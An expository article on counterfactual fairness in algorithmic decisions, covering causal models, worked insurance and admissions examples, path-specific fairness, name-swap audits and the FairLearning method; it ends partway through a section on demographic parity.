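# Counterfactual fairness in automated decisions when only some actions are allowed

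## What counterfactual fairness requires of a decision

Counterfactual fairness requires that an automated decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group, such as another race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed this requirement in *Counterfactual Fairness* for insurers, lenders, employers and police forces that rely on machine learning, meaning programs that learn to predict outcomes from records of past cases. Those records may reflect past discrimination, and a program that fits them well will tend to repeat it.

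Research on fair algorithms grew quickly after a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Many US states and localities use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, even though race was not among its inputs. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both statements were true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry explains. Computer scientists then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect predictor cannot, outside special cases, give both groups the same rate of wrong flags and the same chance of reoffending at each score.

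The two sides were arguing about rates within groups. Counterfactual fairness instead concerns whether a particular person's race had a causal effect on the prediction about them.

### Variables, causes and background factors

A car insurer wants to predict each customer's accident rate, which is the outcome, Y. The customer's race is the protected attribute, A, a characteristic that must not lead to worse treatment. The features, X, are whatever else the insurer can observe about the customer, which in this example is only how red the car is. The insurer's formula takes A, X or both and computes a prediction, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), which the insurer uses to set the premium. The insurer has complete control of Ŷ because it writes the formula, but it cannot control Y.

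Kusner and colleagues tell the following story about these variables. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, for reasons that have nothing to do with driving, and they are no more aggressive than anybody else. The insurer cannot observe aggressiveness. A causal graph records the story by drawing an arrow from each cause to its direct effect:

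A → X ← U → Y

U stands for aggressiveness. The descendants of A are the variables that A affects, directly or through other variables. On the graph, these are the variables that can be reached from A by following the arrows. X is a descendant of A, but U and Y are not.

A graph shows which variables affect which, but not how much. Showing how much requires a structural causal model, a framework that the fairness literature takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model consists of observed variables, background factors, and an equation for each observed variable that describes how its causes produce it. Background factors, together written U, are unobserved causes that nothing else in the model affects. If you knew all of them, you could use the equations to compute every observed variable. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) therefore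 treat a particular setting of U as a description of one person at one point in time. We can then describe the same person in a world where their race is different by keeping U fixed and changing A.

### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual here is the value a variable would have had for the same person if A had been different. Pearl's method computes it in three steps. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example loosely based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority predicts fraud from income. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and income I, on a scale from 0 to 1, is given by I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9.

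1. **Abduction.** Reason back from what you observe to the background factors. For Bob, U = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. **Action.** Strike out the equation for the protected attribute and put the alternative value in its place, here N = 0. Leave every other equation alone.
3. **Prediction.** Run the equations forward with the same U. Bob's income as an immigrant would have been 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

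Pearl calls the last step, which recomputes everything downstream of the change, "prediction", but it is not the same as Ŷ. The authority's program gives the real Bob a 0.2 probability of fraud. To pass the test, it must give the same probability to an immigrant with an income of 0.7. If the equation were 0.5 + 0.4N + U, the counterfactual income would be 0.5 and the program might fail where it now passes, so the result depends on the causal model as well as on the program.

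Bob's case is easy because we can calculate U exactly from his income. Often the evidence only narrows the possible values of U. A student's grades and test scores are evidence of how much the student knows, but many levels of knowledge could have produced them. Abduction then yields a probability distribution over U, which the other two steps use in place of a single value.

### The 2017 definition

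Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction that a person would receive with the protected attribute set to a, all three steps included. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and protected attribute a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take. The condition has to hold for all combinations of x and a.

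The left side is the probability that this person receives prediction y in the actual world. The right side is the probability that the same person would have received y if A had been a′ instead of a. The terms after the vertical bar must be the same on both sides because they are the evidence about the real person from which abduction infers U. The definition therefore uses A both as evidence about the person and as the variable to change.

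The equation requires equal probabilities, which is slightly weaker than requiring equal predictions. The two requirements differ only if the formula adds its own randomness, for instance through a lottery with a separate draw in each world. The person then has the same odds in both worlds but may win in one and lose in the other. Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, object that this makes the definition less than fully individual. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, answers them in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He regards the cases where the two versions differ as practically useless, and prefers the version above because it makes explicit that the predictor may condition on A and X. For a lottery, at least, equal odds seem to be the right requirement.

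Researchers are still revising what should stay the same between the actual and counterfactual worlds. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) holds fixed only one latent part of the person and redraws the remaining noise in the counterfactual world. The reasoning is that some disturbances, such as a neighbour distracting a pupil from homework, are accidents and not part of who the pupil is. The 2017 version holds these disturbances fixed as well.

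### The red car in numbers

The insurer's story shows why the definition brings A into the calculation at all. Let A be +1 for drivers in the group that likes red cars and −1 for all others, with half of the drivers in each. Let U be aggressiveness, measured from the average, unrelated to A and with a variance of 1. Suppose that

X = A + U and Y = 3U.

Group and aggressiveness contribute equally to how red the car is, but accidents depend only on aggressiveness. A score of zero means an average accident rate, and a negative score means a below-average one.

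The insurer first tries to be fair by leaving race out. It fits Y to X by least-squares regression, which picks the coefficient that minimizes the average squared error. That coefficient is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 3, because U is the only thing X and Y share, and the variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2, so the formula is 1.5X.

Suppose a driver has A = 1 and X = 1.5, and so a score of 2.25. Abduction gives U = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Action sets A to −1. Running the equations forward gives X = −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and a score of −0.75. The driver's true accident tendency is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 in both worlds, so the insurer overcharges this driver but would have undercharged them if they had belonged to the other group. The score changes by the same amount for every driver, because switching A always moves X by 2 and therefore the score by 3.

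Next the insurer fits Y to X and A together, and the regression returns 3X − 3A. The driver scores 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 in the actual world and −1.5 + 3 = 1.5 in the counterfactual one. Since X − A is U, the formula equals 3U whatever the driver's race, so the prediction is exactly right as well as counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues prove that, for linear models with this graph, regression on X alone is unfair and adding A makes it fair. Leaving out the protected attribute can therefore create unfairness in a world where the outcome had none, because an insurer that may not look at race cannot tell which part of a preference for red cars is related to driving.

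Adding A to the formula does not always make a prediction counterfactually fair. Alongside the red car example, the same paper describes a city that predicts arrests from neighbourhood. Segregated housing makes neighbourhood depend on race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there, so the graph gains an arrow from X to Y. If the numbers above become Y = 3U + X, regression on both variables returns 4X − 3A. A person in this example with the driver's values, A = 1 and X = 1.5, gets a score of 3 in the actual world and 1 in the counterfactual one. The score changes because A influences the outcome that the regression was fitted to predict.

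### A sufficient condition

What separates the good formula from the bad ones is the subject of the first lemma in Kusner and colleagues. *Any prediction that is a function only of non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair.* (A itself counts as a descendant for this purpose.)

To prove this, let W be one or more variables that A does not affect. No chain of arrows leads from A to W, so the value of A is not used to compute W. If we fix the background factors at any value u and change A from a to a′, W stays the same, and so does any function g(W). Abduction assigns the same probabilities to the possible values of u on both sides of the definition, because the evidence on both sides is the same. The prediction g(W) therefore has the same distribution under a and a′, as the definition requires.

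Background factors are never descendants of A, so any function of U qualifies, including 3X − 3A, which equals 3U but uses only variables the insurer can observe. The example also shows that the lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because X is a descendant of A and can still enter the formula if its dependence on A cancels out. The insurer can't rely on this cancellation without a model that specifies what has to cancel.

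The lemma does not address accuracy. A single premium for all customers satisfies it, and Silva points out that a coin flip does too. The definition limits what information may go into a prediction, and it is up to the designer to use the rest well.

### One person in two worlds

In the red-car world, checking whether two people with the same features but different races receive the same prediction gives the wrong answer about fairness for both formulas. We can see why by comparing the driver above with the same driver's counterfactual, and then with a different driver from the other group who owns an equally red car.

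| Formula | The driver (A = 1, X = 1.5) | The same driver with A = −1 (X = −0.5) | A different driver (A = −1, X = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5X | 2.25 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3X − 3A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

An auditor who matched drivers on car colour would approve 1.5X and reject 3X − 3A. But the higher score that 3X − 3A gives the driver in the last column reflects a real difference between two people. That driver has U = 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. They bought a very red car despite coming from a group with no special liking for red cars, which in this model is a sign of aggressive driving. Kusner and colleagues make the point in their supplement with the same equation, X = A + U. When A affects X, a person's features would have changed had A been different, so matching on X compares two different people instead of one person under different values of A.

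A more cautious approach requires only that the share of favourable decisions be the same whether everybody's A is set to 1 or to 0. An experiment can in principle reveal how the population would fare under each setting, whereas nobody can observe one person under both. But Loftus and colleagues show that equal averages guarantee little for individuals. Suppose half of the population has U = 1 and receives the decision Ŷ = A, while the other half has U = 0 and receives Ŷ = 1 − A. Half of the population then receives the favourable decision under either setting, so the average effect is zero, even though every person would have received the opposite decision had their A been different.

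Real systems may well not discriminate in such a neatly balanced way, as a defender of averages might reply. Kusner and colleagues observe that this reply is itself a claim about what would have happened to individuals, so it needs the same assumptions that the average was supposed to avoid. They prefer to write the assumptions down so that others can challenge them, although data can never fully confirm the equations, even data from experiments.

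### How the rival criteria differ

Three older criteria serve as the usual points of comparison.

- *Fairness through unawareness* asks that the formula not use A explicitly.
- *Demographic parity* asks that predictions have the same distribution in every group.
- *Equality of opportunity* asks that, among people whose outcome is in fact positive (Y = 1), the same share receive a positive prediction in every group.

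The COMPAS dispute was about two criteria related to equality of opportunity. Equalized odds extends equality of opportunity to people with Y = 0 as well, and predictive parity requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. Anyone with the records can check all five criteria without a causal model.

The formula 1.5X passes the unawareness test, but the red-car example is the standard illustration of why passing that test does not guarantee fairness. The formula fails demographic parity because its average is 1.5 in one group and −1.5 in the other. The formula 3X − 3A satisfies both demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the two criteria are nearly equivalent, but Silva denies this.

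Counterfactual fairness conflicts most sharply with equality of opportunity over outcomes that themselves result from discrimination. Kusner and colleagues describe a lender who predicts default. Default depends on having a job, which depends on the applicant's qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced. A qualified applicant who meets a prejudiced employer gets no job and defaults; with another race, the same applicant would have had the job and repaid. A lender who predicts default perfectly satisfies equality of opportunity, since everyone's prediction matches their outcome, but violates counterfactual fairness, because this applicant's prediction changes with race.

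Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect predictor, which *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) counts as a drawback when the difference between the groups is unobjectionable. Counterfactual fairness rules one out when A causes the outcome. The lender should then predict only the part of Y that A does not cause, on the view that people should not be disadvantaged by an injustice they could not control. Readers who think a lender is entitled to price a real risk, whatever its origin, will reject the criterion for this reason. Others will accept some influences of A but not all, as path-specific fairness allows.

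### A rule for predictions, without a list of allowed actions

The 2017 definition uses a protected attribute, features, background factors and a predictor. It includes no set of allowed actions, which amounts to assuming that the designer may choose any formula. Under that assumption, the insurer can adopt 3X − 3A if that is the fair formula. The definition does not account for a budget, a law that forbids the use of race in pricing, or an outcome that the decision-maker can influence but not dictate.

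The original paper referred to fair "decisions", a word that Silva later conceded it had used loosely. A university can predict each applicant's first-year grades separately, but its places are limited, so an offer to one applicant leaves one fewer place for the others. Silva says that the original definition was never meant to handle this kind of allocation across people.

Later work added actions to the theory. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, considered a decision-maker who distributes a limited number of interventions, such as teaching resources for schools, and who can weaken but not eliminate the effect of A on the outcome. Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, found that most research still dealt with fair predictions and relatively little with fair policies, which are rules for choosing actions. They ask how much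 of the disparity in outcomes a decision-maker can remove with the actions available. For example, a company that wants more applicants from under-represented groups can choose which recruiting events to attend but cannot change which industries people prefer to work in.

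## Choosing the protected attribute and the causal paths that count as unfair

Before fitting the equations of a causal model, someone has to decide what the protected attribute stands for and which of its effects on the decision are unfair. Data alone cannot settle either question, and the same decision rule can count as fair or unfair depending on the answers.

### What changes when race changes

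In the red-car example, A was a number that could easily be switched from 1 to −1. For a real loan applicant, "had this person's race been different" can mean at least two things. It can mean that the applicant was born into another racial group and lived as a member of it, with the schools, neighbourhoods and employers that would have followed. It can also mean that the lender took the same applicant, with the same history, to be of another race.

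The causal graph depends on whether the protected attribute A means race from birth or race as the lender perceives it. Under the first definition, schooling, address and income are probably all descendants of A, and the lender has to remove A's influence before using them. Under the second, A takes its value only when the lender looks at the application. Schooling and income came earlier, so they are not descendants of A, and a prediction based on them is counterfactually fair. A lender who rejects an applicant for a low income caused by employers' discrimination can therefore pass the test under the second definition and fail it under the first.

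Kusner and colleagues treat "race" as a label for a complex set of events. In their view, setting the protected attribute A to another value at a particular time is shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which might be feasible alone even if nobody could carry them all out together. One such intervention is to put random names on job applications, which changes only "race perception". Their own examples need the broader meaning of race, because in them race affects school grades and employment.

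The modeller must also decide whether to protect the causes of the attribute. A mother's race is a cause of her child's race, not a descendant of it, so the definition would let a lender use it. Kusner and colleagues reply that the modeller should then protect the mother's race as well. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adopts the same rule for a regulator who certifies a bank's lending software, so if religion is protected, the religion of the applicant's parents is too.

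People who agree on the protected attribute may still disagree about what should change along with it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a US Supreme Court case about a man fired for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but the majority held his attraction to men fixed and the dissenters held his homosexuality fixed.

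### Whether race and sex can be causes

Some critics think it is a mistake to sort the effects of a protected attribute into fair and unfair causal paths. A causal model assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change without changing the others. Pearl's method relies on this assumption when it replaces one equation and keeps the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex and race violate the assumption because many of their supposed effects are part of what sex and race are.

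Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to religion. Belief in papal infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than a cause or an effect of it. Philosophers call this relation constitutive. One Catholic can reject the belief and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics swapped Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex and mathematics. More men than women apply to mathematics departments, and people associate the subject with men. On their view, these facts are part of the social meaning of being a man or a woman, so a causal arrow from sex to choice of department wrongly treats the two as separate.

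Their second argument is about why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but discrimination law does not address this kind of wrong because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Rejecting women is different because sex shapes so much else in people's lives. A model that isolates sex from these social patterns leaves out the reason sex is protected.

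Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow a counterfactual that changes a person's race. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary such a category for one person in isolation. The remaining option is to treat race as a biological trait, which they call scientifically outdated. They also reject the reply that the counterfactual can vary perceived race instead. They think this reply serves mainly to make causal modelling convenient, and that it still requires a definition of race.

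Part of their case depends on describing counterfactual fairness as a test that changes a person's race and keeps everything else the same, but the 2017 definition keeps fixed only what race does not affect. They also ask how a modeller could know what race does not affect, and this question does apply to the 2017 definition.

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may be partly made up of social facts but still defend treating it as a cause. For example, if a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, the object's being red caused the peck, and so did its being crimson. These claims describe the same event at two levels of detail. A single graph should not have an arrow from "red" to "crimson", because an object cannot turn blue and stay crimson. Similarly, race can appear in one model and its constituents, such as ancestry, name and schooling, in a more detailed one. Modularity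 then has to hold within each model but not between them.

This works only if the specific changes that count as "a change of race" have roughly the same effect on the outcome, and they may not. Replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, on a résumé could affect an employer differently from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". Mossé and colleagues leave open whether race meets this condition, and say that deciding which features belong to race is partly a moral question.

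Kusner and colleagues' view that an intervention on race is shorthand therefore seems defensible, provided the modeller states what it stands for. The objection has more force against attempts to separate one causal path from another. Full counterfactual fairness removes the influence of sex through choice of department, whether that choice is an effect of sex or part of it. A rule that permits this influence but forbids others has to draw the line that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say does not exist.

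### The Berkeley admissions example

The standard case for drawing that line comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973 it admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. But departments made the decisions, and each admitted men and women at about the same rate. Women had applied in greater proportions to the most selective departments. With D for the department, the graph is

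A → D → Ŷ

where Ŷ now stands for the admission decision.

Suppose a university has two departments. One admits 60% of its applicants and the other admits 20%, for reasons unrelated to sex. A background factor U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, describes each applicant's preference between them. Women apply to the easier department if U is below 0.25, and men if it is below 0.75. The university then admits 30% of women and 50% of men.

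A woman who applied to the harder department must have a U between 0.25 and 1. As a man, she would have chosen the easier department if her U were below 0.75, which covers two-thirds of that range. Her chance of admission as a man would therefore have been 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 20%, or about 47%, compared with her actual chance of 20%. The university fails the test of full counterfactual fairness, although no department treats women differently from men.

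Kusner and colleagues consider the gap acceptable if the choice of department is up to the applicant. Path-specific fairness makes room for this judgement. The modeller lists the paths from A to the decision that are unfair. Let F be the features that lie on none of these paths, and f their actual values for this person. The decision is fair if

P(Ŷ(a, f) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, f) = y | X = x, A = a)

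for every y and a′. The only difference from the original definition is that F keeps its actual values when A changes. If the only unfair path is a direct arrow from sex to admission, the woman stays in the harder department in both worlds, her chance is 20% in both, and the university passes. If each department admitted women 5 percentage points less often than men, her chances would be 15% and 20%, and it would fail.

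Loftus and colleagues extend the idea to features that lie on permitted and forbidden paths at once. Suppose that funding, G, also affects admission, and that it depends on both sex and department. The university may let sex affect funding through the department but not directly. The counterfactual decision is then

Ŷ(a′, G(a′, D(a)), D(a)).

In this counterfactual, the woman keeps the department she chose, receives the funding she would have had there as a man, and is assessed under the admission rule as if she were a man.

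The definition leaves open whether the university should permit the path through the department. In the original 1975 study, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Loftus and colleagues call the free-choice reading a judgement call, because applicants choose a department within a society they did not choose. The answer may also depend on who is deciding, since an education ministry might be able to change how schools steer girls, while an admissions committee cannot.

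Researchers often measure the two kinds of influence as averages over a population. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) does this for race and credit denial. The natural direct effect is the average change in the outcome when A changes but the variables in between keep the values they would have had under the original A. The natural indirect effect is the further change when those variables also move to their new values. Going from men to women in the invented university gives these figures, in percentage points:

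| How departments treat women | Men admitted | Women admitted | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as men | 50% | 30% | 0 | −20 |
| 5 points less often than men | 50% | 25% | −5 | −20 |

### Allowed variables

Chockler and Halpern approach the same problem from a regulator's side. A bank asks the regulator to declare certain variables, such as salary, "allowed" even though they correlate with a protected attribute. The bank must show business necessity, for instance with data showing that without salary its decisions would be so poor that it would stop lending. The test then requires each applicant's decision to stay the same when the protected attributes are changed and the allowed variables are held at their actual values. Chockler and Halpern require equal decisions, not just equal probabilities, because the regulator knows all the inputs to the bank's software.

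It can be hard to justify treating a variable as allowed. For example, a state government hiring budget analysts might prefer graduates of prestigious universities, who have done best in the past, but this preference puts African-American applicants at a disadvantage. A dispute over whether university rank should be allowed could end up in court.

Allowing a variable can make a fair system fail the test. In another of their examples, every woman has a low salary and low impulsivity, and every man has a high salary and high impulsivity. The bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everybody. With no allowed variables, the system is fair. If the regulator allows salary, the test keeps a woman's salary low while changing her sex to male. Her impulsivity becomes high, and the bank rejects her. The effect of sex through salary had cancelled its effect through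 impulsivity, and holding salary fixed removes only the first effect. The system also fails a path-specific test that permits the salary path. Path-specific fairness is therefore usually, but not always, weaker than the full requirement.

Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, gives a reason for allowing the protected attribute A some influence on a prediction. In the paper's example, a transport department predicts accident rates from driving ability to decide who gets a licence. A severe visual impairment is a disability, and so a protected attribute, and it reduces driving ability. The prediction would have been different without the impairment, so it violates counterfactual fairness, yet few people would call it unfair. Beigang concludes that counterfactual fairness is not necessary for fairness and proposes *causal relevance fairness*,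 under which A may affect the prediction no more than it affects the outcome.

The example does show that the full requirement is too strict for some attributes. But the proposed replacement gives a troubling result for the lender from the previous section, whose applicants default because prejudiced employers refused to hire them. Race affects default there, so causal relevance fairness would let the lender pass the whole effect on to the applicant. If named paths are permitted instead, the transport department can allow the path through driving ability, because road safety depends on it, while the lender can still forbid the path through employers' prejudice.

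### What a name swap measures

Many audits avoid causal models by changing only the name or group label on an application. The method comes from labour economics. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

A swap of this kind blocks every causal path through the rest of the résumé, so it measures only the direct effect of the name. In the invented university, changing the sex on each application would reveal the 5-point penalty in the table's second row but none of the 20 points that arise through the choice of department. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, give the example of a 27-year-old man who earns 65,000 a year and has a 60% chance of a loan. Changing only his gender does not describe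 the woman he would have been, because gender affects job opportunities and her income would probably have been different.

The swap can also mislead in the other direction. It would classify the insurer's fair formula, 3X − 3A, as unfair and the unfair one, 1.5X, as fair, just as matching drivers on car colour would.

Recent tests of language models use the same design. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which Vohra and Ravikiran gave models applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after correction for multiple testing. Asking for rankings instead of ratings changed the results about as much as the demographic differences did. The paper also reports that Tonneau and colleagues tested 14.8 million prompts and found that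 different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses. The choice of cue could even reverse the direction of the apparent bias.

The null result is good evidence that, in these tasks, a name alone had little direct effect on the models' decisions. It does not show how the models treat differences in schooling or employment that race itself has produced. A larger sample, such as the 24,024 pairs of résumés that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses for each of fourteen models, makes the estimate of the direct effect more precise but leaves the indirect effects unmeasured. Mossé and colleagues add that inferring an absence of discrimination from such a result requires the moral assumption that no other comparison matters. One such comparison is between applicants from the schools that Black and white students typically attend.

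Name swaps are practical because an auditor only needs to be able to submit applications. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defends a related method, which neutralizes the inputs that stand in for protected attributes and checks whether a particular decision changes. It describes this as a narrower test than counterfactual fairness, but one that doesn't require a causal model. That is a reasonable defence as long as nobody reports the result as showing whether the decision was counterfactually fair.

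### The written record

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires bias audits of automated employment decision tools (*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). An auditor checking counterfactual fairness needs a written record of the choices behind the test. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask designers to state what they take race to be and why, whom they consulted, and what they lose by turning race into a variable. Chockler and Halpern would add an account of how the software computes each input. They imagine a bank that gets permission to use salary and then replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so the permitted salary figure secretly encodes gender, which the bank may not use.

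For graduate admissions, the record might look like this:

| Entry | What it should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | What A means, when it takes its value, and what changes with it | Sex from birth, including its effects on upbringing and schooling |
| Graph | Every arrow, the unobserved causes, and the evidence for each | Sex → department → admission; sex → admission; aptitude → admission |
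| Permitted paths | Each path, the reason for permitting it, and known objections | Sex → department → admission, because applicants choose their department; objection: schooling steers women toward crowded fields |
| Forbidden paths | Each path and the reason for forbidding it | Sex → admission, because sex is not an academic qualification |
| Inputs | The source of each input and how the software computes it | Department as entered on the application form, unaltered |

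The graph entry should also state how much the modeller assumes about the equations and, if experts disagree about an arrow, include each version of the graph. The reasons matter most when somebody challenges a decision. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a regulator who finds merit in a complaint can withdraw permission for individual variables to see which of them accounts for the result.

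## Building a prediction that satisfies the requirement

A designer who fully controls the output, as an insurer controls its pricing formula, can satisfy counterfactual fairness by using only variables that A does not affect. The background factors U meet this condition and may contain most of the useful information about a person. But nobody observes them, so the designer has to infer them from the records using a causal model.

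### The FairLearning algorithm

FairLearning is Kusner and colleagues' procedure for building such a prediction. It needs a causal model and training records that give A, X and Y for each person.

1. **Infer the background factors.** For each person in the records, work out the distribution of U given that person's features and protected attribute, and draw several values from it. If a student's grades are compatible with many levels of knowledge, the draws will be spread over those levels.
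2. **Train the predictor.** Replace each record with several copies, one for each drawn value of U. Then fit a formula that predicts Y from U and from any observed variables that A does not affect. The formula can be a simple regression or a neural network.
3. **Predict.** For a new person, infer the distribution of U in the same way, apply the formula to the possible values, and report the average.

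A and its descendants serve as evidence about U but do not enter the formula. The designer may use Y to estimate the equations of the causal model, but not as evidence about an individual's U, because Y is unknown when the decision is made. A lender, for example, does not yet know whether an applicant will default.

In the arrest example, ordinary regression gave a person with A = 1 and X = 1.5 a score of 3 in the actual world and 1 in the counterfactual one, because Y = 3U + X = 4U + A. FairLearning instead computes U = X − A = 0.5 and fits Y to U alone. The resulting formula, 4U, gives a score of 2 in both worlds. Because it omits the contribution of A, its predictions are too low by 1 for the group with A = 1 and too high by 1 for the other group.

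Later methods use the person's actual and counterfactual versions instead of putting U into a formula. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method by Zuo and colleagues that averages learned representations of the two versions and predicts from the average. Zhou and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024), average the predictions themselves, weighting each by how common that value of A is. In the arrest example with equal groups, this averages 3 and 1 to give 2, the same score as FairLearning. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if the counterfactuals are correct, a predictor built this way can be as accurate as any perfectly fair predictor. How much accuracy it still loses depends mainly on how strongly Y depends on A.

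### Three levels of assumption

All of these methods need a causal model, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption that a designer can make about it.

At Level 1, the designer uses only observed variables that A does not affect. The designer must know which variables those are, but does not need equations or latent (unobserved) variables. This approach loses information, because race and sex affect most of what an institution records about a person.

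Even this modest knowledge can be wrong. Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, give the example of an analyst who predicts salaries. Race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. If the analyst reverses the last of these causal links, the car looks like a cause of salary that race does not affect, so the analyst includes it in the formula. In the paper's equations, switching race changes the car variable by 1, so if the formula multiplies this variable by w, the prediction changes by w.

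At Level 2, the designer uses domain expertise to postulate latent variables, such as a student's knowledge, which might influence grades and test scores without fully determining them. The designer must then defend the claim that this variable exists and that A does not affect it. The data also give only a distribution for each person's value, so some information is lost, and computing that distribution can be slow.

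At Level 3, the designer assumes that the background factors fully determine the observed variables. The usual form is an additive error model, in which each variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term. If women's grades average 3.2 and men's 3.0, a woman with a 3.5 has an error term of 0.3, which becomes an input to the prediction. This method uses everything in her grades that her sex does not explain, but the designer must assume that her error term would also have been 0.3 if she had been a man, which means that sex shifts every student's grades by the same amount.

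### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the procedure on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade (FYA) from race, sex, earlier grades (GPA) and law school entrance exam score (LSAT). They believed that race and sex affect both GPA and LSAT, so Level 1 had no observed variables to use.

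For Level 2 they postulated a single latent variable, the student's knowledge K. The graph has arrows from K, race R and sex S to each of the three measures:

GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + w₁K + v₁R + z₁S, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + w₂K + v₂R + z₂S))

FYA ~ Normal(w₃K + v₃R + z₃S, 1)

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

The sign ~ means "has the distribution". A Poisson distribution describes counts, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. R and S do not appear in the last line because the model assumes that knowledge is unrelated to race and sex.

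The Level 3 version leaves out K and treats GPA and LSAT as linear functions of race and sex plus error terms. It then predicts FYA from the two error terms. Kusner and colleagues trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is larger when predictions are further off.

| Predictor | Inputs to the formula | RMSE | Increase over all features |
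|---|---|---|---|
| All features | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 | – |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 | 2.4% |
| Additive errors (Level 3) | Error terms of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 | 5.2% |
| Latent knowledge (Level 2) | K | 0.929 | 6.4% |

The additive model relies on stronger assumptions than the latent-variable model and uses more of the information in each student's record. It also predicts slightly better, as the levels suggest it should.

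No record shows how the same student would have done as a member of another race, so Kusner and colleagues tested fairness on simulated students. They assumed the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the survey, generated data from it with the students' actual race and sex and again with other values, and compared the predictions. Both the all-features predictor and the unaware one gave different predictions when race changed, though the difference was smaller for the unaware one. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had only a very weak effect on GPA and LSAT in the fitted model.

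An obvious objection is that a method will look good in a world built from its own assumptions. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers normally test causal methods this way, to see how a method behaves with limited data when its assumptions hold. Checking the assumptions is a separate task with its own large statistical literature. Their reply is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of an algorithm. But a law school that wanted to use the predictor would still have to check the assumptions, and the experiment gives it no reason to believe that knowledge, as the model defines it, is unrelated to race.

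### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter questioned whether designers need these causal methods. They argued that counterfactual fairness is "basically" equivalent to demographic parity, which requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group, and offered a proof in each direction.

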